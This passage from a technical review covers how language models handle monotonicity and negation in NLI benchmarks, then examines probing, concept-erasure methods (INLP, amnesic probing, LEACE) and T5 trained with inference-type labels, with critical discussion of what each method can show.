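| Context, with different monotonicity | "You can't live without fruit / strawberries" → "All fruit / strawberries study English" | No entailment → entailment | 14,270 | 1 |
| Context, with the same monotonicity | "He has no interest in seafood / oysters" → "I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters" | Entailment in both | 20,910 | 0 |
| Word pair, with a different relation | "There's a cat on the pc / machine" → "There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree" | Entailment → no entailment | 22,640 | 1 |
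| Word pair, with the same relation | "There are no students / first-year students yet" → "There are no people / women yet" | Entailment in both | 25,960 | 0 |

The researchers tested eight models based on BERT, RoBERTa and BART, an encoder-decoder. For changes to the word pair, the results were:

| Model and training data | DCE (should be 0) | TCE (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SNLI | 0.341 | 0.350 |
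| BERT-base, SNLI + HELP | 0.332 | 0.361 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 0.343 | 0.613 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI + HELP | 0.276 | 0.754 |
| BART-large, MultiNLI | 0.342 | 0.618 |
| BART-large, MultiNLI + HELP | 0.268 | 0.766 |
| RoBERTa-large, four general NLI datasets | 0.294 | 0.682 |
| InfoBERT, three general NLI datasets | 0.291 | 0.674 |

BERT changed its answer about as often when it should not have as when it should have. The larger models distinguished the two cases better, and HELP improved both measures for RoBERTa and BART. This was unexpected because researchers had thought HELP improved only how models treat contexts.

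The models ranked differently when the context was changed. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI was among the most robust models but also among the least sensitive. Its answer changed slightly less often when the new context reversed the label than when it did not, a difference that Rozanova and colleagues attribute to sampling. A model that ignored the context would be perfectly robust, so robustness means little without sensitivity. Training RoBERTa on four general datasets did not fix the problem, while the RoBERTa and BART models trained on HELP were the most sensitive to context. The content of HELP therefore mattered more than the amount of training data.

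The HELP training that produced this gain also lowered RoBERTa's MultiNLI accuracy from 94.1% to 66.8%, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that discouraging shortcuts could lower benchmark scores. But training on a narrow dataset can also overwrite useful things a model learned earlier, and a 27-point drop seems too large for lost shortcuts alone to explain.

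The two measures also record only whether an answer changes, not whether it is correct. A model that reversed every label would get perfect scores on both, so they have to be read together with accuracy. The researchers did not measure the direct effects of *M* and *R*. They suspect that RoBERTa, when trained on MultiNLI, bases its answers on *R* alone, which would explain both its sensitivity to word pairs and its insensitivity to contexts.

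### Negation and its scope

NLI_XY labels each context as a whole. *ScoNe* (2023), by She, Bowman and colleagues, tests whether models can work out a negation's scope, which is the part of the sentence it applies to. It contains 1,202 sets of six examples. In the slightly shortened set below, the hypothesis replaces "horse" with "racehorse". The premise entails the hypothesis only if exactly one negation applies to the phrase containing "horse".

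| Negations | Premise | DeBERTa, general NLI data | DeBERTa, with MoNLI added | InstructGPT, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The cowboy fell off a horse | 82.0% | 96.2% | 99% |
| One, outside scope | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | 86.0% | 87.5% | 97% |
| Two, both outside scope | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | 81.5% | 99.5% | 98% |
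| Two, both in scope | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | 91.0% | 8.9% | 89% |
| One, in scope | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | 5.0% | 100% | 69% |
| One in scope, one outside | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the contest was not very important | 5.0% | 100% | 43% |

DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, at first behaved as though the negations were absent. Training on MoNLI, whose examples contain at most one negation, taught it to reverse the label when a negation applied to the word and to disregard most negations that did not. It still failed when two negations cancelled each other, so it had learned to reverse the label once but not to combine reversals.

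Adding ScoNe's own training examples brought DeBERTa to 100% in every condition. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports the same result for RoBERTa-large. The test substituted words that the models had not seen in training, but it used the same six conditions. These scores show that the models can learn the task, but not how they would handle a new arrangement of negations.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, averaged 82% with its best prompt. A model that ignored negation would score 67%, and most of InstructGPT's errors were on examples where that strategy fails. It did much better when She and colleagues asked it to continue short stories, such as one in which Glen, who is not a fan of maths, finds out that his new school requires calculus. Its continuations fitted the negation in 92% of cases without examples in the prompt and 95% with them. Because InstructGPT could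 handle scope in ordinary text but not in the NLI format, a tester should try more than one format before concluding that a model lacks a pattern.

### Current large models

Chen and Gao found that the large language models of 2023 did no better than chance on a monotonicity test drawn partly from MED. Models have improved greatly since then. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models small sets of rules and told them how to interpret negation. GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 640 items correctly. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, changed the answers of three open models in 54–67% of cases and those of frontier models in 0–15%.

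*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from generalisations that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Models that scored above 90% overall generally handled negation well, although GPT-4o was at or below chance on three patterns when it had no examples to follow.

A model with high accuracy can still answer inconsistently when questions are reformulated. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each. In one original question, the model is told that it is raining and that rain makes the ground wet, and is asked whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the conditional with "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all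 five versions right for only 60.3% of them. The five-version score was 86.6% for GPT-5.4, 86.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 89.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 96.9% for o4-mini.

The five-version score is demanding, since a model that got each version right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 86% of the time. The type of error is more informative than the score. GPT-5.4-mini stayed correct on 98.7% of passive rewordings but only 72.4% of contrapositives, so the logical changes caused more errors than the grammatical one. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length raised its consistency on nested negation from 50% to 94%, but lowered it on "all" and "some" questions from 92% to 20%, because it often answered "cannot be determined" when the premises did determine the answer.

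Some models also tend to give the same answer regardless of the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 mostly open-weight models on inferences such as the one from "probably" to "might". They scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on the "yes" items and the "no" items, so a model that always said "yes" would get zero. Only nine beat chance. The way a question expressed negation, as in "incorrect" or "not correct", changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect ordinary usage, since people often ask "is it not correct that…?" when they expect a "yes".

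Word overlap also remains a problem. In Japanese, *Taro-shika ko-nakatta* means "only Taro came" and *Taro-wa ko-nakatta* means "Taro did not come". The sentences contradict each other but differ only in the particle after the name. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 and six other models did well on simple items and kept their answers when the content words changed. All seven struggled with pairs that looked alike but differed in meaning, and were often confident in their wrong answers.

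These differences between models matter for research on hidden states because outside researchers can examine only models with published weights, and several of those are much less consistent than the best closed models. A high score from GPT-5.6 Sol is no reason to expect that an eight-billion-parameter Llama encodes a rule, so researchers need to run the behavioural tests on the same model they plan to examine.

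### What answers can rule out

She et al. wrote four short programs that a model might be following on ScoNe. One ignores negation and fails whenever exactly one negation is in scope. Another reverses the label whenever the sentence contains exactly one negation, whatever its scope. It would fail on the sentence about the cowboy who did not fear anything, and on the sentence with one negation in scope and another outside it. Both programs would score 67% overall, but they fail in different conditions, so scoring each condition separately can distinguish them.

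The other two programs are correct. One stores a separate yes-or-no value for each negation, recording whether it is in scope, and reverses the label if exactly one value is yes. The other counts the negations in scope and reverses the label if the count is one. Both give the same answer to every ScoNe item, so a model's score on that test can't show which one it resembles. Finding out requires checking whether the model's hidden states contain two yes-or-no values or a count.

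## Reading the pattern with a probe, and removing what the probe finds

Researchers usually begin examining a model's hidden states with a linear probe. They leave the model unchanged while training the probe, unlike in experiments that train the model with the pattern's label. If the probe finds the pattern, researchers can erase the directions it relies on and see whether the model's answers change.

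### Training a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model encodes the link in a substitution, where the category in one premise is the subject of the other. We run the model on many premise pairs, some with the link and some without, and save one hidden state *h* from each run, using the same layer and token. We then label each state by whether its pair has the link, train the probe on some of the states, and test it on the rest.

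For a property with *k* possible values, the probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

The matrix *A* has one row of weights for each value, so *Ah* is a list of *k* dot products. The vector *b* adds a constant to each, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts *A* and *b* to give the correct values high probabilities. With only two values, the probe needs only a single direction *v* and a constant *c*. It predicts "link" when *v·h* + *c* is above zero and "no link" otherwise.

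Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could work out the property by itself. A hidden state might contain the words of both premises without any comparison between them. A probe with its own hidden layers could make that comparison and predict a link the model had never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input.

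The probe has to read a token whose hidden state could contain the answer. In a decoder-only model, that rules out every token before the second premise. Researchers often train a separate probe on each layer. They should choose the best layer using development data, since the highest of, say, 32 test scores will be partly luck.

These choices can change the result a lot. For monotonicity in RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, one study reports 59% from the hidden states of the two substituted words, and a later one reports 75% from the first token. The two studies also trained their probes differently, so the choice of token may not explain the whole gap.

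### Baselines for a probe's score

A probe's accuracy means little until we know what score to expect if the model had not computed the property.

| Baseline | What it uses | What an equally good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Nothing; it always gives the most common answer | The probe has learned nothing useful |
| Bag of words | The words of the input, without their order | Certain words give the property away |
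| Untrained model | Hidden states from the same network with random weights | The model's training contributed nothing |
| Control task | The real hidden states, with random labels | The probe can memorise labels for familiar inputs |

The majority baseline depends on how the researcher groups the patterns. The most common EntailmentBank type makes up 20% of the steps. But if the probe only has to separate the three main kinds of substitution from everything else, always answering "not substitution" scores 56%.

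A bag-of-words classifier is especially useful for these types because phrases such as "is a kind of" and "can mean to" often accompany them. The untrained model is also a hard test, because even with random weights a transformer gives different words different vectors. A probe can learn to recognise words from these vectors and guess the property from the words.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure memorisation. In their main example, the real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

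They tested this on ELMo, a language model that came before BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have got much of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

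Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. If words are easier to identify from some hidden states than from others, a high control score partly reflects the hidden states. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing probes on the same states than for comparing layers or models.

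A control task also has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, so they had found something besides position. For substitution, the matching control would assign each premise a random label and use that label in every pair containing the premise.

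### Rare patterns and shared content

Some patterns are too rare to probe. The EntailmentBank steps that Zhang and colleagues labelled include about 21 examples of property inheritance, 41 of the if-then type, 46 of the example type and 51 of generalisation.

With so few examples, a probe can fit the training data perfectly without learning anything. A hidden state in BERT-base has 768 numbers, and in a space that large, a flat boundary can separate 21 points from another 21 however we assign the labels, barring unusual coincidences. Only the test score is informative, and if we hold out four examples for testing, a probe that is right half the time would get all four right once in 16 attempts. Even if we tested on each of the 21 steps in turn, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The problem would barely show in the overall score, since a probe that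 never predicted property inheritance would lose only 0.4 points.

The common patterns are easier to test, but not by as much as the size of the dataset suggests. Lee and colleagues labelled 264 examples from EntailmentBank's test set by hand, using the six original categories. They found 75 substitutions, 53 inferences from a rule and 48 further specifications. With 48 test items, the margin of error around a score of 80% is still about 11 points.

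How the researcher splits the data matters as much as its size. EntailmentBank trees have about three steps on average, and the conclusion of one step is often a premise of the next. Splitting the steps at random would therefore put the same sentence in both training and test data, and a probe could learn that steps about scars tend to be substitutions. A better split puts all the steps of a tree, and of any trees that share its facts, in the same set.

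The stricter split in NLI_XY, where training and test data share no contexts or word pairs, also limits what a control task can show. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can only remember random labels for words it saw in training. Its control score should therefore be close to chance on test items with entirely new content, because the split already largely prevents memorization from raising test scores, which is the effect the control is meant to detect.

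### Probing for word relations and monotonicity

In their original NLI_XY study, Rozanova and colleagues probed six models for the two properties that determine the label, monotonicity and the relation between the substituted words. For each item, they joined the final-layer hidden states of the two words into one vector. This vector can be used to probe for monotonicity as well as the word relation because each word's hidden state in an encoder can draw on the whole context.

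They trained 20 linear probes of varying complexity for each property. In the control tasks, each word pair or context kept the same random label throughout. They used a small training set and a large test set because a property that a probe can learn from few examples is more likely to be readily available in the hidden states. The scores below come from the probe with the highest selectivity. The baselines in the last row follow from the make-up of the test set.

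| Model and training data | Monotonicity probe | Word-relation probe | Accuracy on NLI_XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI + HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% |
| BART-large, MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 60.6% |
| BART-large, MultiNLI + HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49.1% |
| BERT-base, SNLI + HELP | 73% | 51% | 44.8% |
| Always the most common answer | 50.6% | 40.5% | 59.5% |

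The results for RoBERTa fit the idea that a model needs to encode both the word relation and monotonicity. Before training on HELP, probes could read the word relation well from its hidden states but monotonicity poorly, which is consistent with the model treating every context as upward. After training on HELP, the monotonicity score rose by 25 points and task accuracy by almost 22. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that explicit monotonicity features go together with success on this kind of inference.

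The other models support that conclusion less well. BART's task accuracy rose by almost 19 points after training on HELP, although its monotonicity score rose by only three points. BERT matched the monotonicity score of the HELP-trained BART but did worse on the task than a model that always answers "no entailment". BERT's weak word-relation score may be one reason.

RoBERTa's probe score for the word relation fell by eight points after training on HELP, while its answers became more sensitive to changes in that relation. So a property can become harder to decode while having more influence on the answer.

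The monotonicity scores may also partly reflect a shortcut. The contexts in the test set are new, but they contain words that also appear in the training set, such as "no", "not" and "every". A probe could get many items right by detecting these words, even if the model doesn't represent how they affect the noun. Comparing the probe with a bag-of-words classifier would show how much of the score this shortcut explains.

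### Erasure by iterative nullspace projection

If a model uses the directions a probe has found, deleting them should change its answers. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used way to delete them, iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

Suppose a two-class probe has learned the direction *v*, with length 1. The matrix

*P* = *I* − *vvᵀ*

removes the part of a hidden state along *v* and leaves everything perpendicular to it. (*I* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.) The vectors that remain lie in the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give zero, so the probe can no longer tell the classes apart. But another probe might still succeed using a different direction. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no new probe beats the majority class. If the columns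 of *B* are all the directions removed, the final projection is *P* = *I* − *BBᵀ*.

An invented example with three-number hidden states shows how this works. Suppose the first probe for monotonicity uses *v*₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its projection matrix is:

```
P₁ = I − v₁v₁ᵀ = [  0.64  −0.48   0 ]
                 [ −0.48   0.36   0 ]
                 [  0      0      1 ]
```

For an upward item with hidden state (2, 1, 1), the dot product with *v*₁ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The projection subtracts 2*v*₁, which is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1). The table shows the same steps for a downward item.

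| Stage | Upward item | Downward item |
|---|---|---|
| Original hidden state | (2, 1, 1) | (−0.4, −2.2, −1) |
| After removing *v*₁ | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | (0.8, −0.6, −1) |
| After also removing *v*₂ = (0, 0, 1) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |

After the first round, the third number still separates the items, so a second probe finds it. After the second round, the two vectors are identical.

On real data, INLP usually leaves some of the information behind, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word vectors, where a linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, that accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer could still recover the gender association 85.0% of the time.

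### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned erasure into a test of which properties a model uses. They erased a property from BERT's hidden states, ran the rest of the model on the altered states, and measured how well it still predicted words. They argued that the model was using the property if accuracy fell, and that the property contributed little if it didn't.

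A fall in accuracy could also come from general damage, so the study includes two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, which should do less harm than removing the property. The second gives the model the correct value of the erased property and retrains its output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure must have removed something else.

Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Erasing information about whether a word begins a phrase had almost no effect (94.0% to 94.2%), even though a probe could decode that property with 85% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 59%. Across the six properties they studied, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure.

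They took the phrase result to mean that this part of BERT does not use phrase boundaries. But phrase boundaries had only two classes, and INLP removed 36 directions for them, compared with 264 for parts of speech. The same result could occur if the erasure missed the phrase-boundary information that the model uses.

### The NLI case study

A failed erasure is easier to spot in NLI_XY, where the correct label depends on both the word relation and monotonicity. Rozanova and colleagues (2023) therefore used NLI_XY to test amnesic probing itself. They worked with the first token's final-layer hidden state, which is the input to the model's classifier. They erased the word relation, monotonicity, a combined property with six values (one for each pairing of the two), and the entailment label.

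The last of these was a check on the method, because a model's classifier should depend on information about the label however the model reaches its answer. The table gives the results for two RoBERTa-large models that both scored about 80% on the task. The first had extra training on HELP, and the second is the one the researchers call "double-finetuning".

| Property erased | Probe accuracy, HELP model | Change in task accuracy, HELP model | Probe accuracy, second model | Change in task accuracy, second model |
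|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 80.6% → 40.2% | +0.06 points | 62.7% → 26.2% | +0.11 points |
| Monotonicity | 87.7% → 41.4% | −0.09 | 89.8% → 46.5% | 0 |
| Both combined | 64.5% → 20.5% | +0.32 | 57.6% → 8.1% | −1.67 |
| Entailment label | 78.1% → 40.6% | −1.57 | 82.8% → 57.9% | −16.53 |

The HELP-trained model still had an accuracy of 78% after erasure. A classifier's output cannot contain more information about the correct label than its input does, so the label information was still there, and the classifier could use it even though the probes could no longer detect it. The usual reasoning therefore can't be right when it leads to the conclusion that the model does not use the word relation or monotonicity, and barely uses the label it is supposed to output.

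The second model behaved more as expected. Erasing the label lowered its accuracy from 80.2% to 63.7%, close to the 59.5% it would get by always answering "no entailment".

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of the effect, as it is for the weaker models. For BERT trained on SNLI and HELP, erasing the combined property raised accuracy from 45.8% to 59.4%. The new score is almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "no entailment", so BERT may well have lost the information and fallen back on that one answer. The number of answers that changed would be more informative than the change in accuracy.

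The random control also couldn't distinguish a property the model ignores from one that the erasure missed, because removing small numbers of random directions never affected accuracy.

### Keeping only the probe's directions

Rozanova and colleagues then tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing. They kept the directions the probes had found and deleted everything else, replacing *h* with *BBᵀh*. In the numerical example, this turns the upward item into (1.2, 1.6, 1) and the downward item into (−1.2, −1.6, −1). They started with the first probe's directions and added more in each round, measuring how quickly the classifier's accuracy recovered.

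Adding the first few directions for the entailment label or the combined property raised accuracy sharply, and adding those for the word relation raised it almost as sharply. Adding directions for monotonicity did not raise it much faster than adding random ones.

Surprisingly, as few as three random directions could restore accuracy to the level of the full hidden state, while other random choices left it far lower. The test therefore needs many random baselines, because a single one could reverse the conclusion.

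The weak result for monotonicity may come from the design of NLI_XY. Monotonicity alone does not predict the label in this dataset, while the word relation partly does, because pairs such as "dog" and "cat" never give entailment. If the final hidden state mostly contains the label the model has already computed, the directions for the word relation would overlap with it and those for monotonicity would not. The difference between the two results would then show which property is correlated with the label, not which one the model used to compute it.

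Unlike erasure, mnestic probing can show that a few directions contain enough information for the classifier to work. It can't show that the classifier depends on those directions when the rest of the hidden state is present.

### Why erasing the label changed so little

The intervention probably came too late. By the final layer, a model may already have combined the word relation and monotonicity into a label. Because the label is uncorrelated with monotonicity alone, a linear method can erase monotonicity without affecting the label. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a similar effect with gender, which may be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses. The late intervention could explain why erasing either property had no effect on the two RoBERTa models, but not the last two rows of the table. The combined property determines the label, so erasing it completely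 would also remove any linear trace of the label.

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too few dimensions. Each hidden state in RoBERTa-large has 1,024 dimensions, and each round of INLP removes only one direction for a two-class property. But this can't be the whole explanation, because erasing the label did considerable damage in the second model, and later experiments on BERT found large effects after removing only 12 to 45 well-chosen directions.

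They also suspect that the hidden states are highly redundant, with the same information present in many places. The result with three random directions supports this. But INLP is supposed to deal with redundancy by training new probes until none succeeds. Any surviving copies must therefore have been in a form that those probes could not detect.

The copies may have been non-linear. Rozanova and colleagues set this possibility aside because the model's final classification layer is linear. A description in Hugging Face's RoBERTa code also calls the classifier "a linear layer on top of the pooled output", but the code itself, as quoted in the forum thread *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, applies one layer of weights, then a non-linear function (tanh), then the output layer. This is a network with one hidden layer, the same kind that recovered gender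 from word vectors after Ravfogel and colleagues had erased it.

The other possibility is that the probes missed a linear direction because they had too little data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that erasure is guaranteed only on the examples used to fit it. The NLI probes had at most a few thousand training examples, while RoBERTa's classifier learned from far larger datasets and might use a direction the probes never found. The monotonicity results hint at this, because after erasure the probe for the HELP-trained model scored 41.4% on a two-way choice. Reversing its answers would give 58.6%, so the test items still differed in some way.

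Two further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could train a probe with the same structure as RoBERTa's classifier on the erased states. If this probe recovered the label where a linear probe failed, the information was non-linear. Researchers could also fit the erasure on the test items. If task accuracy then collapsed, the original probes had missed a linear direction.

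### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP can also remove too much. Each round fits a direction to whatever weak signal is left, and over many rounds the directions become increasingly random. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the direction between the average vectors of the classes. In the numerical example, the two items differ by (2.4, 3.2, 2). Removing that one direction makes them identical, whereas INLP had to remove two. On the gender task, one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP did, and it disturbed the other relations between words less.

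*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, if and only if all classes have the same average vector. One direction of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a class is its score for that class's average vector. With a convex loss, its average loss is therefore at least as high as if every example were replaced by its class average. If all the averages are equal, this replacement gives every example the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

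LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes these averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Its formula is

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*QW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average hidden state. The matrix *W* rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, *Q* picks out the part correlated with the property, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from *h*. For a two-class property, LEACE removes only one direction, so the number of rounds INLP needs is a poor guide to how many dimensions a property occupies, although Rozanova and colleagues use it as a rough estimate.

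Because LEACE does so little damage, researchers can apply it at every layer, fitting each eraser after removing the property from the layers before it. Otherwise, a later layer might rebuild the property. In the LEACE paper, removing part-of-speech information this way from LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. An older, less precise method raised the error to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

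The choice of erasure method also affects where a property seems to matter. Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT had its greatest effect at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. Linear probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to decode can differ from the layer where erasing it does the most harm.

### How far erasure counts as causal evidence

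Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the original amnesic probing study with all three methods. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after erasing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

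| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

INLP removed 240 to 779 directions and failed the random control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did even more harm. The newer methods removed 12 to 45 directions and passed every time. The study covers only BERT and reports single runs, but the differences are large. The results support using mean projection or LEACE to test whether a drop in accuracy comes from the erased property.

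The NLI case has the opposite problem, since accuracy hardly dropped. LEACE might not help, because it also leaves non-linear information in place. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method based on non-linear probes, but removing one kind of non-linear information may leave others. The LEACE team conjectures that hiding a property from every non-linear classifier is not feasible in general without destroying other information.

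A drop in accuracy does not always show that the model relied on the intended property, either. According to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), a probe gives some weight to other features even under conditions that favour learning only the intended one. Deleting the directions the probe finds can therefore remove those features too.

Changing a property to a different value may work better than deleting it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared the two in BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb depends on whether "boy" is singular or plural. Separate probes measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how completely each method changed the subject's number. INLP, which deletes the property, scored 0.33. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but moves the hidden state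 to the other side of their boundaries, scored 1.0 and disturbed the number of the other noun only slightly more than INLP did.

Part of this gap may come from the measurement, since the checking probes were not trained on hidden states with number erased. Canby and colleagues suggest that this reflects a problem with erasure itself. English has no version of "boy" that is neither singular nor plural, so no real sentence would produce the erased state. The same applies to most contexts in NLI_XY. Replacing "a" with "no" reverses a sentence's monotonicity, but there may be no sentence that would produce a hidden state with monotonicity removed.

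## Models trained with the pattern's label

Probing and erasure test a trained model for a pattern that was not labelled in its training data. Researchers at the University of Manchester instead labelled each inference with its pattern and trained transformers with those labels. They make the most direct claim that transformers encode substitution, conjunction and specification in latent space. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "the inference rule is encoded in the latent space" of their model, which they describe as using symbolic patterns alongside word associations.

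The labels are the ten inference types defined on EntailmentBank. Training a transformer with these labels can show that it is able to learn the types, but provides much less evidence about a transformer that has never seen them.

### Adding the label to T5

Zhang and colleagues trained several models to read two premises and write the conclusion. Most of their results are for T5, an encoder-decoder model. They compared training without labels to training with a short statement such as "the inference type is argument substitution", which they put either before the premises in the encoder's input or before or after the conclusion in the decoder's text.

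They then measured how closely the model's conclusions matched the annotators'. BLEU counts shared word sequences, here up to three words long, and a perfect match scores 1. BLEURT is a trained model that rates similarity in meaning, and its scores can be negative. Each cell below gives BLEU, then BLEURT.

| Model | No label | Label before the premises | Label before the conclusion | Label after the conclusion |
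|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 small | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.30 |
| T5 base | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.25 | 0.46 / 0.23 |
| T5 large | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.46 |
| T5 3B | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.60 / 0.44 |

Putting the label before the premises helped at all four model sizes, which is better evidence than the result for T5 base alone. The T5 base gain means little by itself because it was only 0.04 BLEU, and the same model gained between 0.02 and 0.06 when Zhang and colleagues removed any one of five types from the data.

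The other two positions gave mixed results. A decoder generates text from left to right, so a label placed after the conclusion cannot guide that conclusion and can only affect what the model learns during training.

Zhang and colleagues infer from the success of the first position that the inference takes place inside the encoder. This doesn't follow, because T5's decoder can attend to every hidden state the encoder produces, including those over the words of the label, and so could be acting on the label itself. T5 small and T5 large also improved when the label appeared only in the decoder, before the conclusion.

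### The label comes from the answer

A simpler explanation for the higher scores is that the label is a hint about the conclusion the model's output has to match. The annotators chose each label by comparing the premises with the conclusion in EntailmentBank, and BLEU and BLEURT compare the model's output with that same conclusion.

The premises "seeing requires light" and "reading requires seeing" support both a substitution (reading requires light) and a plain conjunction. The label indicates which conclusion the annotator wrote, so a model given the label would score higher even if it were no better at inference.

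Zhang and colleagues also report that the label reduced T5 base's test loss from 0.61 to 0.45, which they take as a sign that the label helps training. But test loss measures how well a model predicts the annotator's conclusion, so the same hint would lower the loss.

Two further experiments could test whether the inference type improves the model's reasoning or only gives it a hint about the conclusion. One would replace the annotators' labels at test time with labels a classifier predicted from the premises alone. The other would give the model a different hint about the conclusion, such as its length or first word. If that hint raised the scores as much as the inference type did, the gain from the inference type would have little to do with rules.

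The researchers also named and described the inference type in prompts, without training the models on these labels. With no worked examples, BLEU rose from 0.47 to 0.52 for GPT-4 and from 0.44 to 0.51 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. These labels were hints too, but the result suggests that ordinary models can use a description of an inference pattern that they were not specially trained to follow.

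### Asking for a different conclusion

A better test of what T5 learned keeps the premises and changes the label. Zhang and colleagues did this with T5 base on many premises, including those about blacktop (it is made of asphalt concrete, and asphalt has a smooth surface). The second set of outputs below comes from "a pumpkin contains seeds" and "fruit contains seeds".

| Requested type | Blacktop premises | Pumpkin premises |
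|---|---|---|
| Argument substitution | The blacktop is made of smooth surface | Fruit can contain pumpkin seeds |
| Argument insertion | Asphalt concrete blacktop has a smooth surface | A fruit in a pumpkin contains seeds |
| Frame conjunction | Asphalt and blacktop have the same surface | A pumpkin and fruit both contain seeds |
| Generalisation | A blacktop is a kind of asphalt | A pumpkin is a kind of fruit |

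Because only the label changed, it must have caused the difference in T5's output. A plot of separated clusters cannot show this causal effect. T5 has not memorised one conclusion for each pair of premises, and it mostly keeps to the same subject matter while changing the form of the sentence.

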